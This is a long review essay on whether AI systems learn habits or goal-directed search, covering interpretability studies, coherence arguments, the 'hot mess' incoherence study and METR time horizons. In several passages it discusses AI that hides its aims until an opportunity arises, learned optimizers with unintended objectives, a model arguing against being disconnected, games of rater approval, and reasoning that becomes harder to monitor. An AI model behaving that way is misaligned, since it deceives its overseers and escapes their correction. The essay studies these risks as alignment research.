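Board games are unusually well suited to calculation. A program that looks ahead in Go uses the actual rules, so it can work out exactly what position any sequence of moves would produce. A mind planning how to deal with people has to predict their behaviour with a model that is partly wrong, and each further step adds to the error. In Go and chess, players can also see the whole position. If even Stockfish needs learned judgement under these conditions, a planner in the ordinary world will probably need more of it.

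The games provide much less evidence about which heuristics would survive. In two-player chess or Go, whatever helps one side hurts the other equally. A program that tended to spare struggling opponents would lose points, and training would remove the tendency. No third player can notice generosity and repay it, and there is no later game in which a reputation would matter. We therefore can't infer from the disappearance of mercy in a chess program how a superhuman mind would treat business partners or neighbours, because helping them can benefit both sides.

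The rules of a game also fix the program's goal in advance. AlphaGo Zero is trained on the game's result $z$, which is determined by the rules of Go, so no amount of play can lead it to prefer an interesting loss to a dull win. A company training a language model has no comparable measure of whether the model cares about the person it is talking to. It has only ratings of what the model wrote, and a model can get the same ratings because it cares about people or because it has learned what raters like.

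## Inspection of what trained networks have learned

Interpretability researchers examine the computations inside a trained network, which can sometimes help them distinguish between two models that earn the same ratings. One model might rely on many learned associations between situations and responses, while the other might search for the reply that raters would score highest and behave differently when nobody was rating it. Researchers have long disagreed about which kind training is more likely to produce.

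### What training is likely to produce

Millidge's case for the first kind starts from how training works. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, he points out that almost all current machine learning is amortized, meaning that training adjusts a network's settings until its outputs resemble good answers or it repeats behaviour that earned reward. Reward shapes the network's responses, but the finished network need not represent reward or try to get more of it. In an unfamiliar situation, its behaviour depends on how its learned responses generalize.

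Direct planning also becomes much harder with many possible actions, chance and hidden information, all of which exist in the world outside board games. This is partly why Millidge expects a mostly amortized hybrid, though he says he is still very uncertain.

Millidge illustrates what extra computing power does for a learned mapping by imagining a language model asked for a textbook from the year 2100. The training data contain no such book, only present-day guesses about its contents, so a better model writes better imitations of those guesses. By the same reasoning, a network trained on a great deal of considerate behaviour would copy it more faithfully as it improved. It would have no step at which it compared kindness with a more advantageous alternative, and the main danger would be that it extended the behaviour wrongly to unfamiliar cases.

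Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022, describes minds of this sort. A "shard" is a learned influence on decisions that activates in situations like those where reward strengthened it. A child praised for sharing toys at nursery may learn a tendency to share that is strong around toys and weak around money. On this theory, a person's values are a collection of such tendencies, which compete or combine in each decision. Millidge takes the theory to imply that future AI will resemble a system that learned responses from reward more than it resembles AlphaGo, and he thinks this outcome is quite likely.

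Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training could produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer by this definition, because it keeps water in a bottle only because a designer optimized it, and it doesn't search for anything itself.

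Training searches through possible settings of a network, and some of those settings make the network itself run a search. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons why training might produce such networks. Suppose a network has to guide people between any two of 1,000 places in a town. It could store directions for each of the 999,000 possible trips, or it could store a map of a few thousand streets and a short method for finding routes. The map and method take up far less room and also work for trips that never came up in training. This advantage grows as the tasks become more varied, and training tends to favour compact solutions. But stored answers are faster, so training that rewards speed will favour them.

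If training does produce an optimizer, its internal objective may differ from the one its trainers intended. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but the planners it produced want many other things and use contraception. A learned optimizer could behave well throughout training because its objective happened to require the same actions as the intended one, then behave differently when circumstances changed. The swap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe needs a system that is at least partly an optimizer and can compare a habit with an aim.

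Millidge accepts that a network could learn to run a search internally, but doubts that this happens easily in present networks. Search needs repeated steps and branching, and a standard language model produces each word in a single pass, with a fixed amount of computation and no way to loop back. He adds that a search might instead form across many passes if earlier ones could leave information for later ones.

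### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

A language model could do arithmetic by learning an exact procedure that works for numbers of any size, or by memorizing a great many sums. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models with between 6 and 70 billion adjustable settings and found that they do something in between.

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer contains thousands of neurons, which are numbers that are high for some inputs and low for others. A neuron with a high value raises the scores of certain possible next words.

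Nikankin and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of the model that matter for arithmetic. They gave the model a problem such as 21 + 17 and saved the values its components computed. Then they gave it an unrelated problem, such as 226 − 68, and replaced one component's values with the saved ones. If this moved the answer from 158 towards 38, the component carried information that the answer depended on. Repeating the test across the network identified a small set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on these problems. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for each of the four operations.

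Nikankin and colleagues then charted the value of each important neuron for every pair of numbers. One neuron had high values for subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of those answers. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. The researchers listed rules like these and matched a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the problems the rule covers. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation.

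No single rule produces the answer. Suppose, for illustration, that one group of neurons favours answers from 150 to 180. A second favours answers ending in 8, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 8. A third favours answers near 155, because the numbers are close to 225 and 70. The first two groups leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third favours 158, so the model reaches the answer without borrowing a ten the way a child does on paper.

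A match between a neuron and a rule might be a coincidence, so Nikankin and colleagues also switched neurons off. Switching off every neuron for one rule lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 points on the problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. The remaining rules compensated for part of the loss. In one model with public snapshots from its training, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage they checked, so the rules did not replace an earlier exact procedure. When the largely rule-based method failed, it was usually because the relevant neurons, though numerous enough, pushed too weakly towards the right answer.

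The method can only find rules that a researcher thinks of looking for. The models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes digit-by-digit procedures harder to carry out, and they had to answer at once. A model that writes out its working could follow an exact procedure even if it did each step with rules of thumb. For answers in a single pass, though, the study supports Millidge's picture quite strongly. If models store considerate behaviour in the same way, it may come from many narrow rules acting together, with no single component for kindness that a calculation could replace.

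### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler predicted the positions of planets using ellipses and other geometric patterns. Isaac Newton later explained these patterns with a law of gravity that also applied to problems Kepler's patterns could not solve. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained to predict orbits has learned patterns like Kepler's or a law like Newton's.

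Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then tested how it handled a new task after seeing a little data, rather than examining its neurons. Any learner has to guess beyond its examples, and its inductive bias is the kind of guess it tends to make. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need only a few examples to work out the force on a planet.

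The network's force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further on forces from 10,000 solar systems and had a program look for a formula that fitted its predictions. Newton's law and the formula for one of the samples were

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad F\propto\cos\big(\cos(2.19\,m_1)\big),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Five samples gave five different formulas, all of them nonsense as physics. A comparison system that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

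Part of the test may be unfair. A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier star, so the positions contain little information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in the law. The planet does make the star wobble slightly, but Vafa and colleagues rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and Jupiter moves the Sun by only about a third of that. The lack of information about mass can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, since the network's training data included distances throughout.

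The design of the network seems to matter. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that did recover the law from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the cause of an ordinary network's failure as unclear and investigates it, along with the role of inductive bias.

Vafa and colleagues used the board game Othello to find a clue to what networks learn instead. They trained several networks on records of games until nearly all the moves they proposed were legal, then trained one further to reconstruct the board from the moves so far. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board usually allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The network had kept what it needed of the position to predict the next move. In another test, they gave each possible board an arbitrary label and trained networks on a few examples.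 A network should give the same label to two games that reach the same board. On this measure, a transformer, the design that most language models use, scored 0.70 if it had first been trained on millions of games and 0.71 if it had not.

A model that learns from ratings of its replies could easily end up in the same position with people. If two situations call for the same reply, but it helps someone in one and only looks helpful in the other, training gives the model little reason to distinguish them. The model might then be considerate in every familiar case without representing anyone's welfare, and its behavior in unfamiliar cases would depend on which features of the familiar ones it had kept. Such a model would be less likely to deliberately replace kindness with calculation, because it would have no aim to calculate towards, but that wouldn't make it safe to rely on.

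### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have also found networks that look ahead. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the Leela Chess Zero network with its external search switched off, so it chose a move in one pass. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, since these were most likely to need calculation. In one, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook checkmates from h4.

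The network keeps a separate set of values for each of the 64 squares. If it looks ahead in this puzzle, the values for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although no piece goes to h4 until two moves later. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, and copied the resulting values for one square at a time into the run on the original board. In the tenth layer, copying the values for the square of the third move reduced the odds of the right first move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Copying those for the most influential unrelated square would have lowered it only to about 37%.

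They also found a connection that often carries information from the later square to the earlier one. Setting this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such connections, had a large effect on the choice of move in more than a tenth of the puzzles. Finally, they trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of classifier on an untrained network.

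Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer requires. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead. How much it looks ahead depends heavily on the position. The network has no loops, so any such search happens in a single pass. Millidge's doubt about search within a single pass therefore seems a little too strong, at least for short searches in a game with exact rules.

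However, the result of the look-ahead does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examined the same network layer by layer, recording the move it would choose if it stopped at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the right move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not at the last. Most of these puzzles required a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its look-ahead worked much as it did in the puzzles it solved, and in 97% of cases its own evaluation rated the position after the right move higher than the one after the move it chose.

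The later layers appear to favour safe play. Adjusting the network's internal values so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats let it solve 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Safe play was presumably a good habit in the games it trained on. The usual training procedure would have taught the network to play the sacrifice in these puzzles, because Leela's full search puts an average of 93% of its visits on the right move. But such positions probably never came up in training, so nothing corrected the habit.

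Here the network's habit overrides its calculation. A network could likewise keep a kind habit even if some of its internal computation favoured a selfish action. But the chess habit survived only because training did not test it in the positions where it failed, and a kind habit would be no better protected.

### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible, and solving levels of arbitrary size is PSPACE-complete. Several groups have studied a network that learned the game from reward alone, with no built-in rules for predicting what a move would do and no built-in planning procedure. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that the network nonetheless forms plans internally, and that altering a plan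 changes what it does.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that the network's internal plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and training rewarded this behavior.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the procedure in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. The network keeps a set of grids laid over the board, and a high value on a square in one of them means, for example, that a box there will move right. It extends some paths forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so that another route can take over. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses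 the weaker.

When Taufeeque and colleagues erased the stored contents of the 59 grids that hold paths, the network's solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap exists because there are more path grids, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the rate by 41.3%. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after the researchers made the connections that lengthen paths 1.4 times as strong, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

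This is a fairly clear case of learned search, and it partly supports Millidge's point about design, since the network has loops, running three layers three times for each move. But it is far from a mind that could review its own habits. The network represents the positions of the targets in their own grids, while the aim of getting boxes onto them is implicit in the connections that build the paths. The studies found no part of the network that represents this aim as something it could compare with another aim.

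### Rhymes chosen in advance

Language models plan a little too. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, writes rhyming couplets. They had expected it to improvise each line and look for a rhyme only at the last word. To check, they built a substitute for the network whose components correspond to recognizable concepts, then traced which components influenced the output.

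The first line of one couplet was about a carrot and ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the concept of a rabbit was already active, and the line it wrote led up to the word "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the concept, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the concept of green, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. The word chosen in advance therefore influenced the words before it, so the model had planned the ending rather than reached it by chance.

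This evidence comes from a few examples studied with a laborious method. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, describe it as qualitative and propose much simpler tests, which they apply to rhyming and question answering. The plan also covers only one line, and the model may have learned it as a habit of good verse. A network can learn a technique for looking ahead without any general disposition to weigh its options.

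### When the model can write down its steps

Reasoning models are language models trained to write out long chains of thought before they answer. Each word still comes from one pass through the network, but later passes can build on earlier ones by reading what the model has already written. This removes much of the obstacle Millidge saw to search inside a language model.

One puzzle is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each once. There are up to 7,680 ways to order the numbers, choose the operations and place the brackets, and a model is unlikely to find the answer in one pass. If it can write out its steps, it might add the numbers, get 27, which is too high, and try something else. It might then work out that 8 divided by 8 is 1, 7 minus 1 is 6, and 6 times 4 is 24. Each step is a quick learned response, but together the steps form a search, because the model tries possibilities,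 checks them and drops the failures. It skips most of the 7,680 combinations by trying the ones that look promising.

Millidge treats chains of thought as a very basic form of direct optimization, similar to a person concentrating on a problem. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* similarly describes the language model as guiding a search through possible chains of thought. When developers reward the chains that reach a right answer, training builds those chains into the model. AlphaGo Zero improved in much the same way.

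But a chain of thought that reads like a search may not work like one. A model could learn to write "let me check that" because the phrase tended to appear in rewarded answers, without the check affecting the conclusion. The chess results show that a network can compute the right move and still play another. Whether learned habits override mathematical reasoning in the same way is an open question.

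Models' reasoning may also become harder to see. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found the chains of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models may search internally, as the Sokoban network does, or training may have turned searches that once needed many written steps into stored answers. Reading the output isn't enough to tell which, and a model that searches internally would be closer to the learned optimizer that worried Hubinger and colleagues.

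A model may produce a helpful reply in a single pass without computing what it would gain or lose by helping. A model that writes at length can list the consequences of helping, estimate them and compare the totals, even if each step is still a heuristic. It could then replace a kind response with a calculated one, though whether it does depends on what training has taught it to look for.

### How far inspection reaches

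Most of this evidence comes from small networks or single tasks. The Leela and orbit networks have about 109 million adjustable settings each, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Finding a mechanism is also much harder when nobody has described it in advance. Jenner and colleagues could search for look-ahead because they knew which square the rook would go to, and Nikankin and colleagues could recognize a rule about even numbers because they already understood arithmetic.

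Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand networks fully by identifying their components and describing how these interact. Lindsey's update says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Its tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are useful for monitoring, but not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team as a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

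Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of settings. He argues that many neurons once seemed to mix unrelated concepts because of ordinary design faults, which later networks mostly lack. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to work out what millions of neurons do together, and whether the result is a search or a very large collection of rules.

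None of these studies examined kindness. To test for it directly, researchers would have to find where a model represents another person's welfare, if it does, change that representation, and see whether the model's help changed. They would also have to do the same for whatever represents the model's own advantage. If only the second change affected the help, the help would be a means to an end, as the pawn is for Stockfish. In chess, researchers could test against a known right move, but there is no agreed description of what concern for a person would look like inside a network.

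## Tests of whether more capable models act more consistently

Nobody can yet read a large model's aims from its neurons, so researchers have looked for signs of them in its behaviour. To replace a kind habit with calculation, a mind needs a fairly stable aim to calculate towards. Someone who drops a friend on Monday for the sake of a career, and decides on Tuesday that careers don't matter, has not replaced friendship with calculation. If models pursue aims more steadily as they become more capable, it becomes more plausible that they would replace kindness with calculation, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

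### Why efficient agents might have consistent preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that training for efficiency makes a system's preferences consistent enough to express as a score. Their claim belongs to an older family of coherence arguments. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay ten cents to exchange a drink for one it likes better. Starting with juice, it pays for coffee, then for tea, then for juice again. It now has the drink it started with and 30 cents less. Mathematicians have proved that if an agent's preferences avoid such cycles and meet a few other conditions, they fit a utility function, which scores outcomes so that the agent always chooses the option with the highest expected score. Training that punishes waste should remove the cycles and so push a system towards having a utility function.

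Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this says very little about how the system will act. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument as follows. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but some behaviour is not goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. For example, a machine that only twitches maximizes the function that gives 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts the same point.

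The objection matters for kindness because a person who always gives up their seat on the bus can be perfectly consistent. Their utility function gives a high score to giving up the seat. An agent that becomes more consistent would lose a kind habit only if the habit conflicts with something else the agent wants more.

The theorems also assume that an agent can rank any two outcomes. Someone might be unable to choose between a job in Lyon and a job in Turin, even after the Lyon firm adds €1,000 to its offer. They can avoid being exploited by never accepting an offer clearly worse than one they have turned down. They then waste nothing, although no single score describes their preferences. An AI that refused to measure people's welfare on the same scale as its other goals might avoid waste in the same way.

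*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) accepts Shah's logic but argues that the pressure towards goal-directedness is real, even though the theorems don't guarantee the result. An agent that notices it has paid 30 cents for nothing has a reason, by its own standards, to change. How far such changes go probably depends on what the agent's preferences are about. A more consistent agent will look more like a planner if its preferences mostly concern the future state of the world, and more like a person of firm principles if they mostly concern its own conduct. The theorems don't determine which kind of preferences training produces, so the question is partly empirical.

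### Steady mistakes and scattered ones

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted that intelligence brings consistency. He pointed out that people, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, undermine their own plans and keep changing their objectives. To test the idea, he asked four people to list AI models, animals and other organisms, well-known humans, and institutions, 60 entities in all. Five others ranked the list by intelligence and six more ranked it by coherence, without knowing his hypothesis. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

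This survey measured impressions, and its question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A thermostat does well on the first because it has only one goal, while a company that skilfully pursues a hundred different projects does badly on the first and perhaps well on the second. One reply to Sohl-Dickstein's post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, suggests that an agent can seem less coherent while being more goal-directed and less like a machine that responds to stimuli.

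In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured consistency rather than relying on impressions of it. They gave a model the same question many times and split its error into squared bias, which reflects the error common to all the attempts, and variance, which reflects the differences between them.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over all the questions $q_i$ in a set:

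$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}.$$

The measure is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its mistakes have no steady tendency. Hägele and colleagues compare failures at low values to those of a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, and failures at high values to industrial accidents.

In programming tasks, each automatic test of the model's code either passes or fails. Suppose the code passes a test in 24 of 30 attempts, or 80%. The average error is 0.2, the squared bias is $(1-0.8)^2 = 0.04$, and the variance is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$. The error-incoherence is $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$, the same as the pass rate. The two are equal for any single pass-or-fail test, so the more often a model passes a test, the more its failures on that test count as incoherent. If a model's pass rate on a test rises from 20% to 80%,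 it fails a quarter as often, but its error-incoherence on that test rises from 0.2 to 0.8.

### Longer reasoning, more scattered failures

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models in several sizes. These models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are now far more capable. The tasks were difficult science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), and questions such as whether the model would accept being shut down or having its goals changed. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the science and general-knowledge tests, they used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set.

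They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them on average. Across all the models and kinds of task, variance made up a larger share of the error when the reasoning was longer. On the programming tasks, longer attempts also failed more tests. By the arithmetic above, error-incoherence should be lower where a model fails more often, so the formula alone does not explain the rise.

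Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the whole pattern. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question into those with more than the median amount of reasoning and those with less. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent with each other. This only partly answers the objection. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't settle the researchers' conclusion. Even within one question, the direction of cause is uncertain, since a model may reason for longer because that attempt started badly.

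In one example, the researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and its choice between the two answers changed on almost every attempt. They picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it is not typical. But it shows that a model can argue fluently for keeping itself running without consistently preferring to.

### Larger models

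Model size had a less consistent effect. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer mistakes in every group. On the easy questions, their remaining mistakes also became more consistent. On the hardest, error-incoherence stayed flat or rose, though the trend was noisy. As the models grew, bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hard questions, so it made up a larger share of the remaining error. Results were broadly similar for two other model families, except that error-incoherence did not rise on the hardest questions for Llama 3.

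They also trained transformers to act as optimizers on a small artificial task, finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables that curves 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. The researchers first recorded 20,000 runs of a hand-written program that moved downhill in steps of fixed length. They then trained transformers with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters to predict the program's next step from its current position. Each transformer then took 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points, with every step depending on where its earlier steps had taken it.

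As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over a long sequence. But the networks had only one goal, to reach the lowest point of a bowl, and that point never moved, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a network would do with two conflicting aims.

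### Reducing the scatter

Variance is easier to remove than bias. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from statistical theory, the variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and the bias stayed the same. If one answer has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09, variance makes up 90% of its error. Averaging nine such answers reduces the variance to 0.01 and the total error from 0.10 to 0.02, so variance then makes up 50% of the error.

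Raising the reasoning limit in the company's settings also made errors slightly more consistent for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The effect was much smaller than the difference in consistency between naturally long and naturally short answers. The researchers suspect that a higher limit gives a model more chance to go back and correct its mistakes.

An AI with plenty of computing power could think a plan through many times and act on the average, which would make its behavior more consistent than if it relied on a single line of reasoning. It couldn't average over actions in the same way, because it often can't undo them. Averaging also removes only random errors, so it would leave any consistent tendency in place, whether that is concern for people or indifference to them.

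Hägele and colleagues warn that bias can come from a model that deviates from its training objective or from an objective that deviates from what the trainers wanted. They expect the second kind to dominate where the objective is badly chosen, because a more capable model will meet that objective more exactly. If a company's raters reward replies that look considerate, a better model will produce them more reliably. The study could not measure this because its tasks all had clear right answers.

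### Objections to the study

RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, gave the fullest criticism in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He points out that the paper uses "incoherent" for the share of error that comes from variance, while readers will take it to mean a muddled mind. In his example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all its error is variance, even though it hardly ever makes a mistake. A model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. He also thinks the results on model size tend to contradict the headline claim. For the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

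One of the researchers answered in the comments on *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. He admitted that the blog post announcing the study was sloppy but defended the study itself. He wrote that AI companies are working hard to reduce total error but do not specifically try to change how it divides into bias and variance. He was interested in how a very capable but imperfect model would fail, because departures from its training are less likely to add up to a plan if they are inconsistent across copies or over time. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" and call the effect of longer reasoning their most robust finding.

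The two also disagreed about deception. RobertM thinks the study assumes an AI won't hide its aims. The researcher replied that such deception would show up as bias, since the AI would steadily produce an outcome nobody wanted. That is true if the deception affects the answers being scored, but an AI that answered every science question correctly while it waited for a better opportunity would show neither bias nor variance on these tests.

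*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single measure of scattered failures combines at least three problems with different causes and remedies. If so, developers might fix one cause of the scatter quickly and leave another for years.

RobertM's criticism of the term seems right, and the researcher accepted much of it. But the original measure is still somewhat useful for judging whether a mind would replace kindness with calculation. A mind that reached a different conclusion each time it considered whether kindness was worthwhile would not keep to a policy of dropping it. It would be kind on some occasions and unkind on others, which is dangerous in a different way.

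### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) used a very different test to investigate whether language models have coherent values or only repeat opinions from their training data. They asked models which outcome they preferred in each of many pairs, then checked whether one utility function could account for the choices.

The method gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, which allows for some randomness in the choices. The predicted probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

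$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability using the normal curve. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 1, 0 and −1, each with a spread of 0.5. The model should choose the first over the second 92% of the time, and the second over the third 92% of the time. It should then choose the first over the third 99.8% of the time. If it actually does so only 60% of the time, the utility function fits badly.

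Mazeika and colleagues found that the fit improved as models became more capable. They also examined whether models treat gambles as expected utility theory requires, so that an even chance of an outcome worth 10 or one worth 0 is valued the same as a certain outcome worth 5. They conclude that increasingly coherent values emerge in larger models without being programmed, and that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to control it.

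Shah's objection is weaker here than against the theorems. Any single history of behaviour fits some utility function, but repeated choices among the same outcomes can contradict each other, and they did so more often in smaller models. The result is therefore informative about the models' answers, though it is harder to say what those answers reveal.

A larger model understands the questions better and knows more reliably that most people would rather save a life than receive a coffee mug, so its answers would become more consistent even if it were only reporting common opinion. Forced choices also hide whether a model, like the job-seeker choosing between Lyon and Turin, is unable to rank two outcomes. A model that has to pick one will produce what looks like a ranking, and a small habit, such as favouring the first option listed, can decide the close cases. Researchers can reduce the effect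 of this habit by swapping the order, but they can't learn from a forced choice whether the model would have preferred not to choose.

The bigger gap is between the outcomes a model chooses when asked and what it does. Many people would consistently rank their health above their savings and still spend nothing on the dentist. A model can likewise say it prefers one outcome without ever acting to bring it about. To show that a model has the kind of aim needed to replace kindness with calculation, researchers would have to show that the same ranking predicts what the model does in long tasks, including when acting on it is inconvenient.

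### How the two findings fit together

Hägele and colleagues studied failures on tasks with right answers, while Mazeika and colleagues studied stated choices that have none, so both sets of findings can be correct. A model might rank outcomes in much the same way every time and still fail unpredictably when it tries to bring about the one it ranks highest. Task length probably matters too. A choice between two short descriptions takes little reasoning, and Hägele and colleagues found the least scatter where models reasoned least.

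Replacing kindness with calculation would require both stable preferences and consistent action over many steps. The evidence for stable preferences is better, although the preferences a model states may have little to do with how it acts. A system with stable preferences but inconsistent execution might reliably conclude that a promise was no longer useful to it, then break the promise clumsily or forget to break it.

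### Longer tasks

The unsteadiness is shrinking quickly in absolute terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's original results showed time horizons doubling about every four months. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models. These evaluations added tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

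At this pace, a one-hour horizon grows to 16 hours in 16 months, and a rough calculation shows how much more reliable a model must become to keep up. Suppose a task succeeds only if every hour of it goes right, and each hour has the same chance of going wrong. A model that completes a one-hour task half the time fails in 50% of hours. To complete a 16-hour task half the time, it must fail in only about 4.2% of them, since $0.958^{16} \approx 0.5$. Even if most of the remaining failures are scattered, there are far fewer of them per hour. This is only an illustration, because real models recover from some of their mistakes and METR has changed its set of tasks since 2025.

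Researchers disagree about the exact numbers more than about the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But if the estimates of how long people take were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 10 hours could then mean a true horizon anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons for 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress at the longer end is therefore more impressive than it looks on METR's scale.

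Several commenters on RobertM's post took such results as a refutation of the hot mess theory, since AI companies are deliberately training models to stay on course for longer. The results are strong evidence that capable models can pursue some aims steadily. But in METR's tests the aim comes from the task, so long time horizons show only that a model can hold on to an aim it was given during a task. That is a weaker ability than having an aim of its own and judging its habits by it.

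That weaker ability could still be enough for an agent to replace kindness with calculation in some form. If a company tells a capable agent to maximize profit over several weeks, the agent could decide that its considerate habits are wasteful for that aim. It would need only the instruction and the ability to follow it consistently, not goals of its own.

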